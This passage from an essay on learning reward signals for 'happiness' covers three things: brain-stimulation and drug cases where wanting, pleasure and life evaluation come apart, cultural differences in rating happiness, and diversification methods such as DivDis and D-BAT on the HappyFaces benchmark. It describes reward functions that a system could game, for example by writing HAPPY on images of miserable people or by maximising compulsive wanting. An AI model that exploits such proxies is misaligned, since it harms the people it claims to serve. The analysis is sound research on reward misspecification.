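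The volunteers did not keep working for the placebo, which shows that they weren't pressing the lever just to pass the time. Four of the five worked for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, although they reported no effects different from the placebo's. All five worked for the higher doses, but they reported liking the drug and identified it as "dope" only at the highest dose, 30 milligrams. A reward function that counted lever presses would rate the smallest dose highly for four of these people, while one that used their reported liking would rate it no better than the placebo.

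The volunteers may have felt something too faint for the questionnaires to detect, and with only five of them, a small difference in ratings would be easy to miss. But the study shows that people can work hard for something without noticing any pleasure from it. The same may be true of people who keep returning to an AI companion. If a system infers what makes people happy from their choices, it will classify a product that increases wanting as one that people enjoy.

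An accurate measure of liking would still leave out much of what people mean by happiness. In *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*, Berridge and Kringelbach say that people have long thought happiness requires at least pleasure and a sense of meaning or engagement in life. In *Towards a functional neuroanatomy of pleasure and happiness*, Kringelbach and Berridge (2009) focus on pleasure because it is easier to study. Engineers choosing a reward signal would have the same reason to focus on it.

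### A woman who pressed all day

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old American woman who had an electrode implanted in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself. She found that it also produced erotic sensations and began to use it compulsively, and it came to dominate her life.

At her worst, she used the stimulator throughout the day and neglected her family and personal hygiene, according to the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access to it, but she always soon demanded it back. In the last two years, the compulsion brought frequent attacks of anxiety, a sense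 of being detached from herself and almost complete inactivity.

When Portenoy and colleagues tested her with the current on, her heart rate and other vital signs rose, as did her levels of the stress hormone cortisol. She lost strength and feeling on her left side, and her verbal abilities got worse while her visual and spatial ones improved. But we can't tell from brain scans or hormone levels how pleasant the sensations were after months of use, or what she thought of her life.

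Whether she was happy depends on how "happy" is read. The stimulator produced erotic pleasure, and she got what she was pressing for. But her health and relationships suffered, and later much of her experience was plainly unpleasant. It is also unclear how to apply a desire account, because she wanted not to want the stimulator when she handed it over but wanted the current when she demanded it back. Her requests for limits look like the meta-preferences that Armstrong hopes to use, but they never lasted long, so a system would have had to decide how to weigh them against everything she asked for the rest of the time.

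### Turning up the voltage

Stimulation can also produce both a good mood and the outward signs of happiness. *Anatomical Correlates of Uncontrollable Laughter With Unilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes laughter accompanied by a good mood during treatment for Parkinson's disease. In *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) recorded another case of raised mood on video. A classifier trained on smiles and one trained on people's moods might both score these patients as happy, although nothing in their lives had changed except the stimulation.

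Matthis Synofzik, a neurologist in Tübingen, Germany, published a case in 2012 with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, which the science writer Lone Frank retells in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*. The patient, a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The stimulation had worked rather well on his symptoms. When the stimulator's battery needed replacing, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10 at each one.

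At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts his happiness was 3 and his anxiety 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety disappeared, and he had a huge smile. He compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he called it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

Up to 4 volts, maximizing happiness and minimizing anxiety would have led to the same choice. At 5 volts, anxiety returned along with the ecstasy. The two men chose 3 volts, where the patient felt roughly normal and the battery would last longer, even though 4 volts had the best ratings on both scales. So even when two readings agree on the best option, people may reject it because of something that neither reading includes.

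The next day, before he went home, the patient asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up because he wanted to be "a little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He told the patient that people should have room for natural changes in mood and be able to experience good events as good. He and his co-authors did not think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they saw no evidence that it would benefit the person enough to justify the cost. They also argued that a patient's request doesn't oblige doctors to exceed the usual therapeutic levels, just as patients don't decide how their pacemakers are set. Frank replies that the pacemaker comparison fails because everyone is an expert on their own mood, while few people understand heart rhythms.

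Frank's reply is partly convincing. The patient was at 3 volts and felt normal when he made the request, so a doctor could not attribute it to euphoria. But he had felt 4 volts the day before, and someone who remembers a very strong reward may want it again for reasons unrelated to how his life would go. A month at 4 volts could have shown how he worked, slept and got on with other people, but nobody tried it, and he soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

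Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders, told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who felt very happy at one setting although her compulsions were no better. She asked him to leave the stimulator as it was. He switched it off because he saw his job as treating her complaints rather than making her happy. Her request suggests that she thought her life was better at that setting, but a clinic visit is too short to show whether she would still think so after months of feeling happy while her compulsions continued.

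Illness can also improve without euphoria. Helen Mayberg, an American neurologist, stimulated a different region in people whose depression had resisted every other treatment. In Frank's account, her first patient suddenly felt a great calm, like seeing the first shoots of spring, but lost it as soon as the current stopped. The lasting improvement in such patients came over months and did not depend on euphoria. One woman went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain that they wouldn't. Mayberg describes her job as bringing people "from minus 10 to 0", after which they have to make something of their own lives.

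Schlaepfer believes that the central symptom of depression is the inability to feel pleasure, while Mayberg believes that it is psychological pain. His group therefore stimulates the reward system, and he says he has never seen hypomania, a mild form of mania, from stimulating the pathway he targets. Too much current there makes people feel, at worst, as if they had drunk too much coffee. If he is right, the harms in Portenoy's case may have come from the electrode's location rather than from stimulating pleasure itself.

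### Choosing between mania and immobility

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who faced a harder choice. Three years after surgeons implanted his electrodes, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and his doctors judged him unable to make his own decisions. Reducing the stimulation restored his normal mood and his judgement, but left him bedridden.

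No stimulator setting gave him both a clear mind and enough movement to care for himself. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) later explained that the margin between immobility and mania had narrowed as his disease progressed. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a body that barely moved, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to look after himself physically. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, when they considered him competent. He chose mania, so they committed him to the ward.

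The patient may have accepted the mania in order to move, rather than chosen pleasure over judgement. The case report doesn't include a rating of how the mania felt, and mania can be irritable or frightening as well as elated. He made the decision while clear-headed but lived with it while manic, so no single version of him evaluated both lives from the same position. A system that tried to maximize life evaluation would have to know whether to use his clear-headed or his manic evaluation. His consent settled that legally, but it didn't show which life was better for him.

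### Drugs and the years afterwards

*Rewiring reward in addiction*, a 2026 review of brain surgery for addiction, describes heroin-dependent patients who felt intense, heroin-like euphoria when surgeons stimulated their brains during an operation. Some surgeons have destroyed part of the nucleus accumbens to stop people wanting drugs. In one group of 78 patients, 42 were abstinent four years later. Eighteen of the 74 assessed had neuropsychological side effects, most of them temporary. Abstinence matters, but it doesn't measure how people felt or what they thought of their lives.

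The long-term effects of heroin are often terrible. Yih-Ing Hser and colleagues followed 581 men who had entered a compulsory treatment programme for heroin addiction in California in the early 1960s. By 1997, 284 of them had died. Euphoria alone didn't cause those deaths, since prison, poverty, infected needles and drugs of unknown strength all contributed. Tolerance also makes the euphoria fade. Still, someone labelling a video of one of these men soon after his first injections might well have chosen "happy".

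Psilocybin, the active drug in hallucinogenic mushrooms, can separate the same features in the opposite direction. Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave a high dose to 36 healthy volunteers who had never taken hallucinogens. Eleven reported strong or extreme fear at some point during the session. Fourteen months later, 64% of the volunteers said the experience had increased their well-being or life satisfaction, and most ranked it among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. A system that judged the sessions by felt pleasure from minute to minute would have stopped some of them.

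These volunteers were unusual because they all had some religious or spiritual practice and had chosen to take part. Most people can tell when they have taken a high dose of psilocybin, so hopes about the drug may have raised the later ratings. People may also judge an experience meaningful partly to make sense of having been terrified.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "functioning" covers health, symptoms and everyday abilities.

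| Case | Felt pleasure | Wanting or choosing more | Functioning | Life evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats that preferred current to food | Not measured | Up | Down | Not measured |
| Heath's septal patients | Up, by their own reports | Up in some | Little benefit; infections and seizures | Not measured |
| Morphine at 3.75 mg (Lamb and colleagues) | No reported change | Up in four of five | Not measured | Not measured |
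| Thalamic self-stimulation (Portenoy and colleagues) | Up at first; anxiety later | Up, with requests for limits | Mostly down | Not measured |
| Synofzik's patient at 4 volts | Up | Asked for a higher setting | Anxiety down; daily life not measured | Not measured |
| Denys's patient | Up | Asked to keep the setting | Compulsions unchanged | Not measured |
| Mayberg's patients | Brief lift, no lasting euphoria | Not measured | Depression improved | Not measured |
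| Leentjens's patient when manic | Not measured | Chosen while unstimulated | Movement up, judgement down | Not measured |
| Heroin over decades | Up at first | Up | Down, with many deaths | Not measured |
| Psilocybin | Mixed, with strong fear in some | Not measured | Not measured here | Up in most |

Only the psilocybin study has an entry under life evaluation, but some newer stimulation studies collect more than one kind of measure. In *Safety and feasibility of nucleus accumbens stimulation in five patients with epilepsy*, Schmitt, Voges and colleagues (2014) recorded both depression and quality of life before surgery and after six months of stimulation. With five patients, though, a real separation between the two would be very hard to tell from chance.

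Most of the electrode cases are single patients, and doctors are more likely to publish a strange case than an ordinary one. All of the patients were ill, so a rise in mood might be relief from the illness rather than pleasure added to a normal life. The early electrodes were crude and often reached several brain systems at once. These cases can show that the features are separable, but not how often they would separate in healthy people.

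The table also lacks the case that would matter most, a person who feels euphoric for years without side effects and otherwise lives a normal life. No such case is known. People can easily deny that Portenoy's patient was happy, because she had an ulcerated fingertip and neglected her family. If a better device gave her the same pleasure without the ulcer or the compulsion, they would probably disagree about whether to call her happy. Thought experiments about simulated lives stipulate that there are no side effects, but a system trained only on data from real patients would have no examples of such pleasure without them.

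## Cultural differences in what happiness means

People also disagree about happiness in ordinary lives, and some of these disagreements are cultural. Raters in Chicago and Kyoto would probably agree that a laughing child is happy and that a man who has just lost his house is not, but they might disagree about a woman sitting quietly in a garden. Even when they agree, their reasons may differ, and those reasons start to matter when a system produces lives unlike any in the labelled clips.

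### Luck, achievement and harmony

In many languages, the word for happiness also means good luck. For *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures*, Oishi, Graham and colleagues (2013) asked collaborators in 30 nations for the local word closest to "happiness" and its definition in the most authoritative dictionary. Two research assistants scored each definition from 0 (no mention of luck or good fortune) to 3 (luck or good fortune as the primary meaning). Luck appeared in 24 of the 30 definitions, but not in those from the United States, Spain, Argentina, Ecuador, India and Kenya. Countries with the same language could differ, as the United States did from Australia, where the definition included luck.

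"Happiness" used to have this meaning in American English as well. Early editions of Webster's dictionary, from 1850 on, all mentioned luck, fortune or fate, but the 1961 edition marked "good fortune" as archaic. In 1812, James Madison spoke of the "happy condition of our country" and attributed it to high wages and the ease of making a living. Presidents had mostly stopped using the word this way in their State of the Union addresses by about 1920. In American books published before 1920, "happy nation" appeared nearly three times as often as "happy person", but after 1920 "happy person" was more than five times as common.

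Madison was describing circumstances, while a modern American who says "happy" usually means a feeling. Someone using the older sense would not call Synofzik's patient happier at 4 volts, because the current changed his mood but not his circumstances. A language model that learned the word mainly from recent American text would presumably learn the newer sense.

Oishi and colleagues also compared the definitions with a Gallup survey of 29 of the nations. People reported less happiness in nations whose dictionary definitions emphasized luck more (a correlation of about −0.4). One explanation is that "happy" describes a rarer condition in those languages, so people who feel equally good give different answers. The correlation is loose, and these countries differ in many other ways. But if the explanation is even partly right, an engineer who translates "Are you happy?" into 30 languages is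 asking questions that differ in meaning.

Dictionaries are only rough evidence of what people mean, though. In *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016) also checked dictionaries, and found luck in the Argentine definition but not in the Italian one, the reverse of what Oishi and colleagues had found. In their main study, they asked 2,799 adults aged 30 to 60, in cities in 12 countries, "What is happiness for you?" Participants answered in their own words. Researchers divided each answer into up to six parts and sorted them into categories, none of which was luck.

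Participants most often described a psychological state. Inner harmony was the most common of these in every country except Croatia, where more people mentioned satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of participants who mentioned each subject at least once. The last column includes only those who described a psychological state.

| Sample | Family | Other relationships | Community and society | Religion and spirituality | Inner harmony |
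|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 61 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 32 |
| United States | 49 | 28 | 8 | 11 | 42 |
| Italy | 20 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 56 |
| Mexico | 18 | 13 | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| Argentina | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 42 |
| North India | 29 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 37 |
| South India | 38 | 23 | 22 | 16 | 56 |

These figures don't fit a simple division between individualist and collectivist countries. Delle Fave and colleagues had expected people in collectivist countries to emphasize relationships more, but Norwegians mentioned them four times as often as Mexicans. Some of the difference may only reflect how much people wrote. Adding up the study's categories shows that the average Norwegian mentioned three and the average Argentine only 1.2, so Norway scores higher in nearly every category. The two Indian samples also differ a good deal, which a single figure for India would hide.

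Inner harmony may have ranked first partly because of how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted inner peace, balance, contentment and general physical and mental well-being as harmony, and together these made up almost 30% of the psychological answers. Inner peace alone made up about 11%. The researchers could reasonably have counted contentment as satisfaction instead, which might have changed the ranking.

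None of the 12 countries is in East Asia, where psychologists have found some of the clearest contrasts with the United States. Yukiko Uchida and Shinobu Kitayama analysed descriptions of happiness and unhappiness written by American and Japanese participants. According to the abstract quoted in MindBlog's *Happiness and unhappiness in East and West* (2009), Americans connected the pleasant experience of happiness with personal achievement, while Japanese participants connected it with social harmony. Japanese participants were also more likely to mention that happiness can disrupt relationships, and to view it with detachment, for example by reflecting that it does not last.

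Uchida's *A Holistic View of Happiness* reports two further studies of this more guarded attitude. She expected Americans to see happiness as a lasting good that each person should pursue, and Japanese people to see it as a passing moment between people that can make others envious and distract the happy person from what is going on around them. In the first study, a questionnaire, the Japanese participants did have the more mixed view. In the second, people's views of happiness were related to how holistically they saw the world rather than to their own well-being. This makes it less likely that the Japanese participants were guarded simply because they were unhappy.

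### The feelings people would like to have

Cultures can also differ in which pleasant feelings they value. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford, distinguishes *actual affect*, the feelings people have, from *ideal affect*, the feelings they would like to have. She predicts that culture influences ideal affect more than actual affect, that the reverse is true of temperament, and that people's choices partly reflect the feelings they value.

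Tsai's theory describes feelings along two dimensions, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from low to high arousal. Excitement and calm are both pleasant, but excitement is high in arousal and calm is low. She reasoned that American culture encourages people to change their surroundings to suit themselves, and that excitement helps them act. East Asian cultures put more weight on adjusting to other people, and calm makes it easier to notice what others need.

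*Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006) tested this in two studies. Participants rated how often they felt states such as "excited", "calm" and "sad" in a typical week, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time). They then used the same scale to rate how often they would ideally like to feel each state. The first study compared European Americans with East Asian Americans, and the second compared European American, Chinese American and Hong Kong Chinese students.

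In the second study, European Americans valued excitement and similar states more than the Hong Kong students did, and valued calm less. Chinese Americans valued excitement about as much as European Americans did, but valued calm more than either other group. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in how much excitement or calm they actually felt. A system that recorded only people's feelings would have missed the differences in what they wanted to feel. In every group, people with a bigger gap between their ideal and actual feelings tended to be more depressed.

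"Happy" was a separate item on the list, so the ratings show which feelings people want, not which ones they call happiness. But the two are connected. Tsai's 2007 review, *Ideal Affect*, quotes two people whom researchers asked to describe their ideal state. A European American wrote that being happy normally meant "doing something exciting", while a student in Hong Kong wanted to be "quiet, serene, happy and positive".

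Later data support the general theory better than they support the original contrast over calm. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 124 datasets from around the world, collected between 2002 and 2023, with more than 31,000 participants. Cultural differences were still larger for ideal affect than for actual affect, and European Americans still valued excitement more than East Asians did. But European Americans had come to value calm more over the two decades. Some studies found the expected difference in calm, others found none, and a few found that European Americans valued it more. Tsai and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including terrorism, financial crises and social media, but do not test them. Labels collected in 2002 could therefore already be out of date as a record of what people want.

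Groups also differ in how strongly they prefer pleasant feelings of any kind to unpleasant ones. Earlier research that the meta-analysis summarizes measured this by subtracting people's ideal level of negative feeling from their ideal level of positive feeling. European Americans had the largest difference, followed by Chinese Americans, and then by people in Beijing and Hong Kong. All these groups wanted more pleasant than unpleasant feelings, but a reward function that counts every increase in pleasure and every reduction in sadness as an improvement comes closest to what the European Americans wanted.

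### What raters see in a smile

These preferences seem to influence how people label faces. *Ideal Affect* describes an experiment in which children aged three to five looked at an excited smile and a calm smile and answered the question "Which is more happy?" More European American children than Taiwanese children chose the excited smile, and Asian American children fell in between. All the children saw the same two smiles, so the difference was in how they judged them. Their task was much like that of the raters who label clips for a classifier.

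Tsai, Blevins and colleagues (2018) predicted in *Cultural Variation in Social Judgments of Smiles* that adults who value excitement would see strangers' excited faces as friendlier than calm ones. In one of their studies, 65 European Americans gave excited faces an average of 3.35 for agreeableness and calm faces 3.12. The 68 Hong Kong Chinese participants gave them 3.10 and 3.15, practically no difference. Both groups rated the calm faces as more competent. So an engineer could find that two groups of raters agree about one quality in a set of faces and disagree about another.

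Even the link between smiling and happiness varies in strength across cultures. In a 1987 study by Paul Ekman and colleagues, 95% of American participants associated a smile with happiness, compared with 69% of participants in Sumatra. Ekman attributed such variation to *display rules*, which are learned rules about what emotions people may show in a given situation. Someone who often sees others smile out of politeness has good reason to treat a smile as weaker evidence of happiness. If that explains the difference, the Sumatran participants may have had the same concept of happiness as the Americans but trusted smiles less.

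When two raters label a clip differently, they may have different concepts of happiness, or they may share a concept but disagree about what the person's face shows. An engineer who sees only the labels cannot tell which. More evidence about the person, such as a diary, could settle a disagreement about the face, but not one about whether a calm, contented afternoon is happier than an exciting one.

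Researchers who measure happiness with questionnaires instead of faces have a similar choice to make. *Happiness around the world* points out that most cross-cultural research has used Western measures, which treat happiness as self-centred and high in arousal. For the study, people in 63 countries completed both an American scale of this kind and a Japanese scale that asks about harmony and connection with others. Engineers who train a system on only one of these scales are choosing one idea of happiness, perhaps without noticing.

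### How averaging hides a conflict

When raters disagree, engineers often average their marks or take a majority vote. Suppose 50 American and 50 Hong Kong raters label three clips. The numbers below are invented and exaggerate the cultural difference to make the arithmetic clear.

| Clip | Americans who mark it "happy" | Hong Kong raters who mark it "happy" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman cheering at a concert | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% |
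| Woman sitting calmly in a garden | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 60% |
| Woman whose face is out of focus | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% |

The garden clip and the blurred face have the same average rating for different reasons. Raters disagree about the blurred face because they can't see it properly, and a sharper picture would probably bring them closer to agreement. The two groups can see the woman in the garden clearly but differ over whether to call her happy. A classifier trained on the averages scores both clips 0.6, and an engineer looking at that score would probably take it for ordinary uncertainty.

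A system rewarded with these average scores would also serve one of the groups badly. It would get a higher reward for sending anyone to a concert than for leaving them in a garden, so it would move people in Hong Kong from a situation that 80% of the raters there called happy to one that only half of them did. The result also depends on which raters the engineers hired. With 90 American raters and 10 from Hong Kong, only 44% would mark the garden clip "happy", and a majority vote would change its label to "not happy".

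If engineers record which rater gave each label, they can detect this kind of conflict. They could train one classifier on the American labels and another on the Hong Kong labels, then compare the two. They would still need a rule for combining the two readings of "happy".

The engineers would also have to decide which groups to compare. Nationality is only one option, as the differences between the two Indian samples suggest. Oishi and colleagues cite research in which young Americans tended to use "happiness" with words for excitement, while older Americans connected it more with peaceful feelings. Engineers who sorted the raters only by country would miss this difference, and some disagreements probably don't follow any grouping they thought to record.

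### When everyone agrees for different reasons

Raters can give the same labels and still mean different things by "happy", and keeping their names with the labels won't reveal the difference. Suppose all 100 raters mark a clip of a man celebrating a promotion at dinner with his parents and friends as "happy", and a clip of a man who has lost his job and quarrelled with his family as "not happy". If the raters resemble the people Uchida and Kitayama studied, many Americans would be thinking mainly of the promotion and many Japanese of the dinner. Someone using the definition in an 1850 dictionary might be thinking of the man's good luck.

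Suppose the system can then give the man one of two new lives. In the first, he keeps winning promotions, but his colleagues envy him and his parents stop calling. In the second, he turns down every promotion and stays on good terms with everybody. A reward for achievement favours the first life and a reward for social harmony favours the second, although both rewards fit the labels perfectly. This is reward splintering as Armstrong defines it, except that some people already equate happiness with achievement and others with social harmony.

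The average label for the dinner is 100%, so the clip looks like some of the best data in the set. Adding raters would not expose the difference, nor would training a separate classifier for each country, because the classifiers would learn from identical labels. Engineers would have to add clips that show achievement or harmony but not both, or ask the raters for something other than a label. Uchida and Kitayama found the contrast by asking people to describe happiness, and might well have missed it if they had only asked who looked happy.

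The garden clip is easier for engineers to handle because the conflict is in their data, even if averaging hides it. The dinner example is more dangerous because a team could check its labels carefully, find almost perfect agreement across cultures, and conclude that "happy" means the same thing everywhere. Armstrong's proposal to generate several readings from the same labels addresses this problem directly. But those readings would have to include the ones that people in different cultures actually hold, and a program has no obvious way to identify them when the labels are unanimous.

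### How much the common core helps

Cultures may differ less than these contrasts suggest. *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies* reviews research outside the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries that supply most psychological data. It concludes that cultures differ mainly in emphasis, since people everywhere seem to value both individual and relational parts of a good life but give them different weights. Other results fit this view. Most of the Sumatrans in Ekman's study did associate smiling with happiness. Americans in the 12-country study mentioned inner harmony about twice as often as positive emotions such as joy, so they don't seem to be interested only in excitement. In Tsai and colleagues' 2006 study, all the groups wanted to feel more pleasant and less unpleasant than they did.

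This helps systems that make modest changes to ordinary lives. A programme that relieves loneliness or treats depression would probably count as an improvement under every reading in these studies. The common core also rules out many absurd extensions, since no group of participants defined happiness as misery or as the production of smiling pictures.

But differences in emphasis can still reverse a decision. Suppose one group gives achievement a weight of 0.7 and harmony 0.3, and another group has the opposite weights. If a change raises achievement by 2 points and harmony by 1, both groups approve. If it raises achievement by 2 points and lowers harmony by 3, the first group's score rises by 0.5 and the second group's falls by 1.5. The groups disagree about this change even though they value the same two things and agree on the facts. Many changes in ordinary life are of the first kind,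 so the labels may contain little information about the weights. A system that searches widely for high scores is more likely to find changes of the second kind.

Some of the agreement may also be only verbal. Delle Fave and colleagues used "harmony" to mean inner peace and balance, and they note that in East Asian cultures it usually refers to relations between people. A hermit could have inner harmony without social harmony, and an anxious person who keeps the peace in their family could have the reverse. Engineers who put "harmony" into a reward because it seemed to be common ground would still have to decide which of these two people was happy.

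## Training models to find rival meanings of one label

When every rater labels the promotion dinner "happy", a system can't use disagreement between raters to find the label's different meanings. Since 2022, several research groups have written programs that can find rival meanings anyway, at least for simple images and short texts. The programs need a second, unlabelled set of examples. Engineers train two or more classifiers on the same labelled examples and reward them for giving different answers on the unlabelled ones. A person then labels one or a few of the disputed examples, and the engineers keep the classifier that got them right.

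In 2022 Aligned AI published a benchmark for this task called HappyFaces. Each image shows a face, smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written across it. In the labelled set, every smiling face has HAPPY on it and every unsmiling face has SAD. The unlabelled set also includes smiling faces with SAD and unsmiling faces with HAPPY. The *mix rate* is the share of these conflicting images in the unlabelled set. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one that sorts by expression and one that sorts by word, without being told which unlabelled images are which.

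Ordinary training would probably produce a classifier that sorts pictures by the word written on them, because the word is more prominent than the face. A system rewarded by that classifier could get a perfect score by writing HAPPY on pictures of miserable people. But the labels fit sorting by word and sorting by expression equally well, and if the engineers had wanted a program that reads text, sorting by expression would be the mistake.

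### DivDis and independent answers

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis. It uses one neural network with a shared part, which turns an image into features, and two or more *heads*, which are small classifiers that each give their own answer. Training adjusts the network to reduce its *loss*, a number that is higher when the answers are worse. The DivDis loss has three parts:

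loss = Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is head number i, and the engineers set the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

L_xent is the *cross-entropy*, which depends only on the labelled images. It is low when a head gives a high probability to the correct label, so minimising it trains every head to fit the labels.

L_MI is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images. It measures how much we learn about one head's answer from the other's:

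L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

The ŷ's are the heads' predictions, and D_KL measures how far the actual frequencies of each pair of predictions are from those we would expect if the heads' predictions were independent. Suppose half the unlabelled images in HappyFaces have the word HAPPY and half the faces smile. If both heads classify by the word, their predictions always match and the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. If one head classifies by the word and the other by the expression, and the mix rate is 50%, each of the four pairs of predictions occurs in a quarter of the images. Knowing one prediction then doesn't help us guess the other, so the mutual information is 0.

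If we rewarded the heads for giving opposite answers, one head could earn the reward by reading the same word as the other and reversing the answer on every unlabelled image, as Lee and colleagues point out. A reward based on mutual information avoids this problem, because we can predict an opposite answer as easily as an identical one.

L_reg is an optional regularizer that compares each head's proportion of "happy" answers with a proportion the engineers choose, often the one in the labelled data. Without it, a head could reduce the mutual information to 0 by answering "happy" for every unlabelled image.

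The trained heads give the same answers on the labelled images, so the engineers need more information to choose between them. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree, and a person labels the top few. In HappyFaces, one smiling face with the word SAD would be enough. The engineers keep the expression head if the person labels it happy and the word head if the person labels it sad. That answer also determines how to label all the other conflicting images.

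Sometimes a person can choose between heads without labelling anything new. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Zeros always appeared next to cars and ones next to trucks. They made heat maps showing which parts of a labelled image influenced each head. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so an engineer who wanted a vehicle classifier could pick the right head from a single map.

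DivDis did far better than training two classifiers separately. In one test, the labelled photographs showed only land birds on land and waterbirds on water, while the unlabelled ones included birds on the wrong background. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two separately trained classifiers reached 34.8% and DivDis reached 82.4%. Separate training did poorly because neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that fits, and two networks trained on the same labels usually learn the same one.

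### D-BAT and opposite answers

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a related method, D-BAT, which trains its classifiers one after another. The first learns from the labelled examples in the ordinary way. The second must also fit those labels, but it pays a penalty on each unlabelled example where it agrees with the first:

penalty = −log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) )

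Here p₁(1) is the probability that the first classifier gives to "happy" and p₁(0) the probability it gives to "not happy", and likewise for the second. The sum in brackets is the probability that the two disagree. If both classifiers give an image a 90% chance of being happy, the sum is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.71. If the second instead gives it a 10% chance, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty falls to about 0.20.

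The reasoning behind D-BAT is pessimistic. Because nobody knows the right answers for the unlabelled examples, Pagliardini and colleagues look for a second classifier that fits the labels but is otherwise as far as possible from the first. If the correct classifier is somewhere between the two, neither can be too far from it. When the two disagree about an example, their combined answer is uncertain, which warns engineers that the example is unlike the training data.

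D-BAT is unsuitable when two readings of a label mostly agree, as readings of "happy" usually do. In HappyFaces with a mix rate of 10%, the correct pair of classifiers agrees on 90% of the unlabelled images, and D-BAT penalizes that agreement heavily. DivDis has a milder form of the same problem. The mutual information between the correct classifiers is 0 at a mix rate of 50% but about 0.53 bits at 10%, so DivDis can reduce its loss by making the heads disagree more often than the correct classifiers do.

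### What the HappyFaces scores mean

Aligned AI scored algorithms on a validation set with equal numbers of all four kinds of image. It reported that DivDis worked best at mix rates near 50%, and that its own methods, then unpublished, did well at lower rates. The best score at a mix rate of 10% was 0.925. Aligned AI also reported a normalised area of 0.903, which is the average score over mix rates from 0 to 30%.

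These scores are less impressive than they look, because an algorithm can get about 0.75 without separating the two features at all. If both of its classifiers read the word, the one meant to read the word gets every image right, and the one meant to judge expressions gets half of them right, since the word matches the expression in half of the validation images. The average is 0.75. Measured from that baseline, 0.925 is 70% of the way to finding both features perfectly, and 0.903 is about 61% of the way. However, the 0.903 average includes mix rates close to 0, where the unlabelled images provide very little basis for separating the word from the expression.

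The company also recreated the tank story that Yudkowsky told. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, trained a classifier on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of forests, and it learned to sort by brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled pictures to find a second classifier, which sorted by whether a picture contained a tank. A person could choose between the classifiers by looking at the two pictures on which their outputs differed most. A reader asked for technical details and was told they would be in a forthcoming paper.

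### Two digits and hundreds of features

People looking at HappyFaces see two features, the word and the expression. A neural network could use many more, such as the left corner of the mouth or the first letter of the word. Armstrong explains on AXRP why an algorithm can still find the two that people see, using images of two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the labelled set, images with two zeros are labelled "zero" and images with two ones are labelled "one". People would say the label could refer to the top or bottom digit. But every curve of every digit also predicts the label perfectly, so the images contain hundreds of usable features.

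If the unlabelled images include many with a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the top and bottom digits differ in those images, so they are the features worth distinguishing. The upper left curve of the top zero never appears without the rest of that zero, so nothing in the images leads the algorithm to treat the curve as a rival reading. If the unlabelled images instead joined the left half of one digit to the right half of another, the algorithm would find different features, even with the same labels. Armstrong says he learned this from building image classifiers rather than from the theory.

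Using unlabelled data partly answers Filan's question about how a system could know which new features are relevant, because the system considers only features that occur separately in that data. But the engineers who collect the data decide, perhaps without realizing it, which readings of "happy" the system can find. For example, footage of bored customers clicking through a survey would separate clicks from smiles, but not achievement from social harmony.

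### Selective disagreement in ACE

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a method for cases where the rival readings of a label usually agree. The engineers set a minimum mix rate, and ACE makes the heads disagree on only that share of the unlabelled examples.

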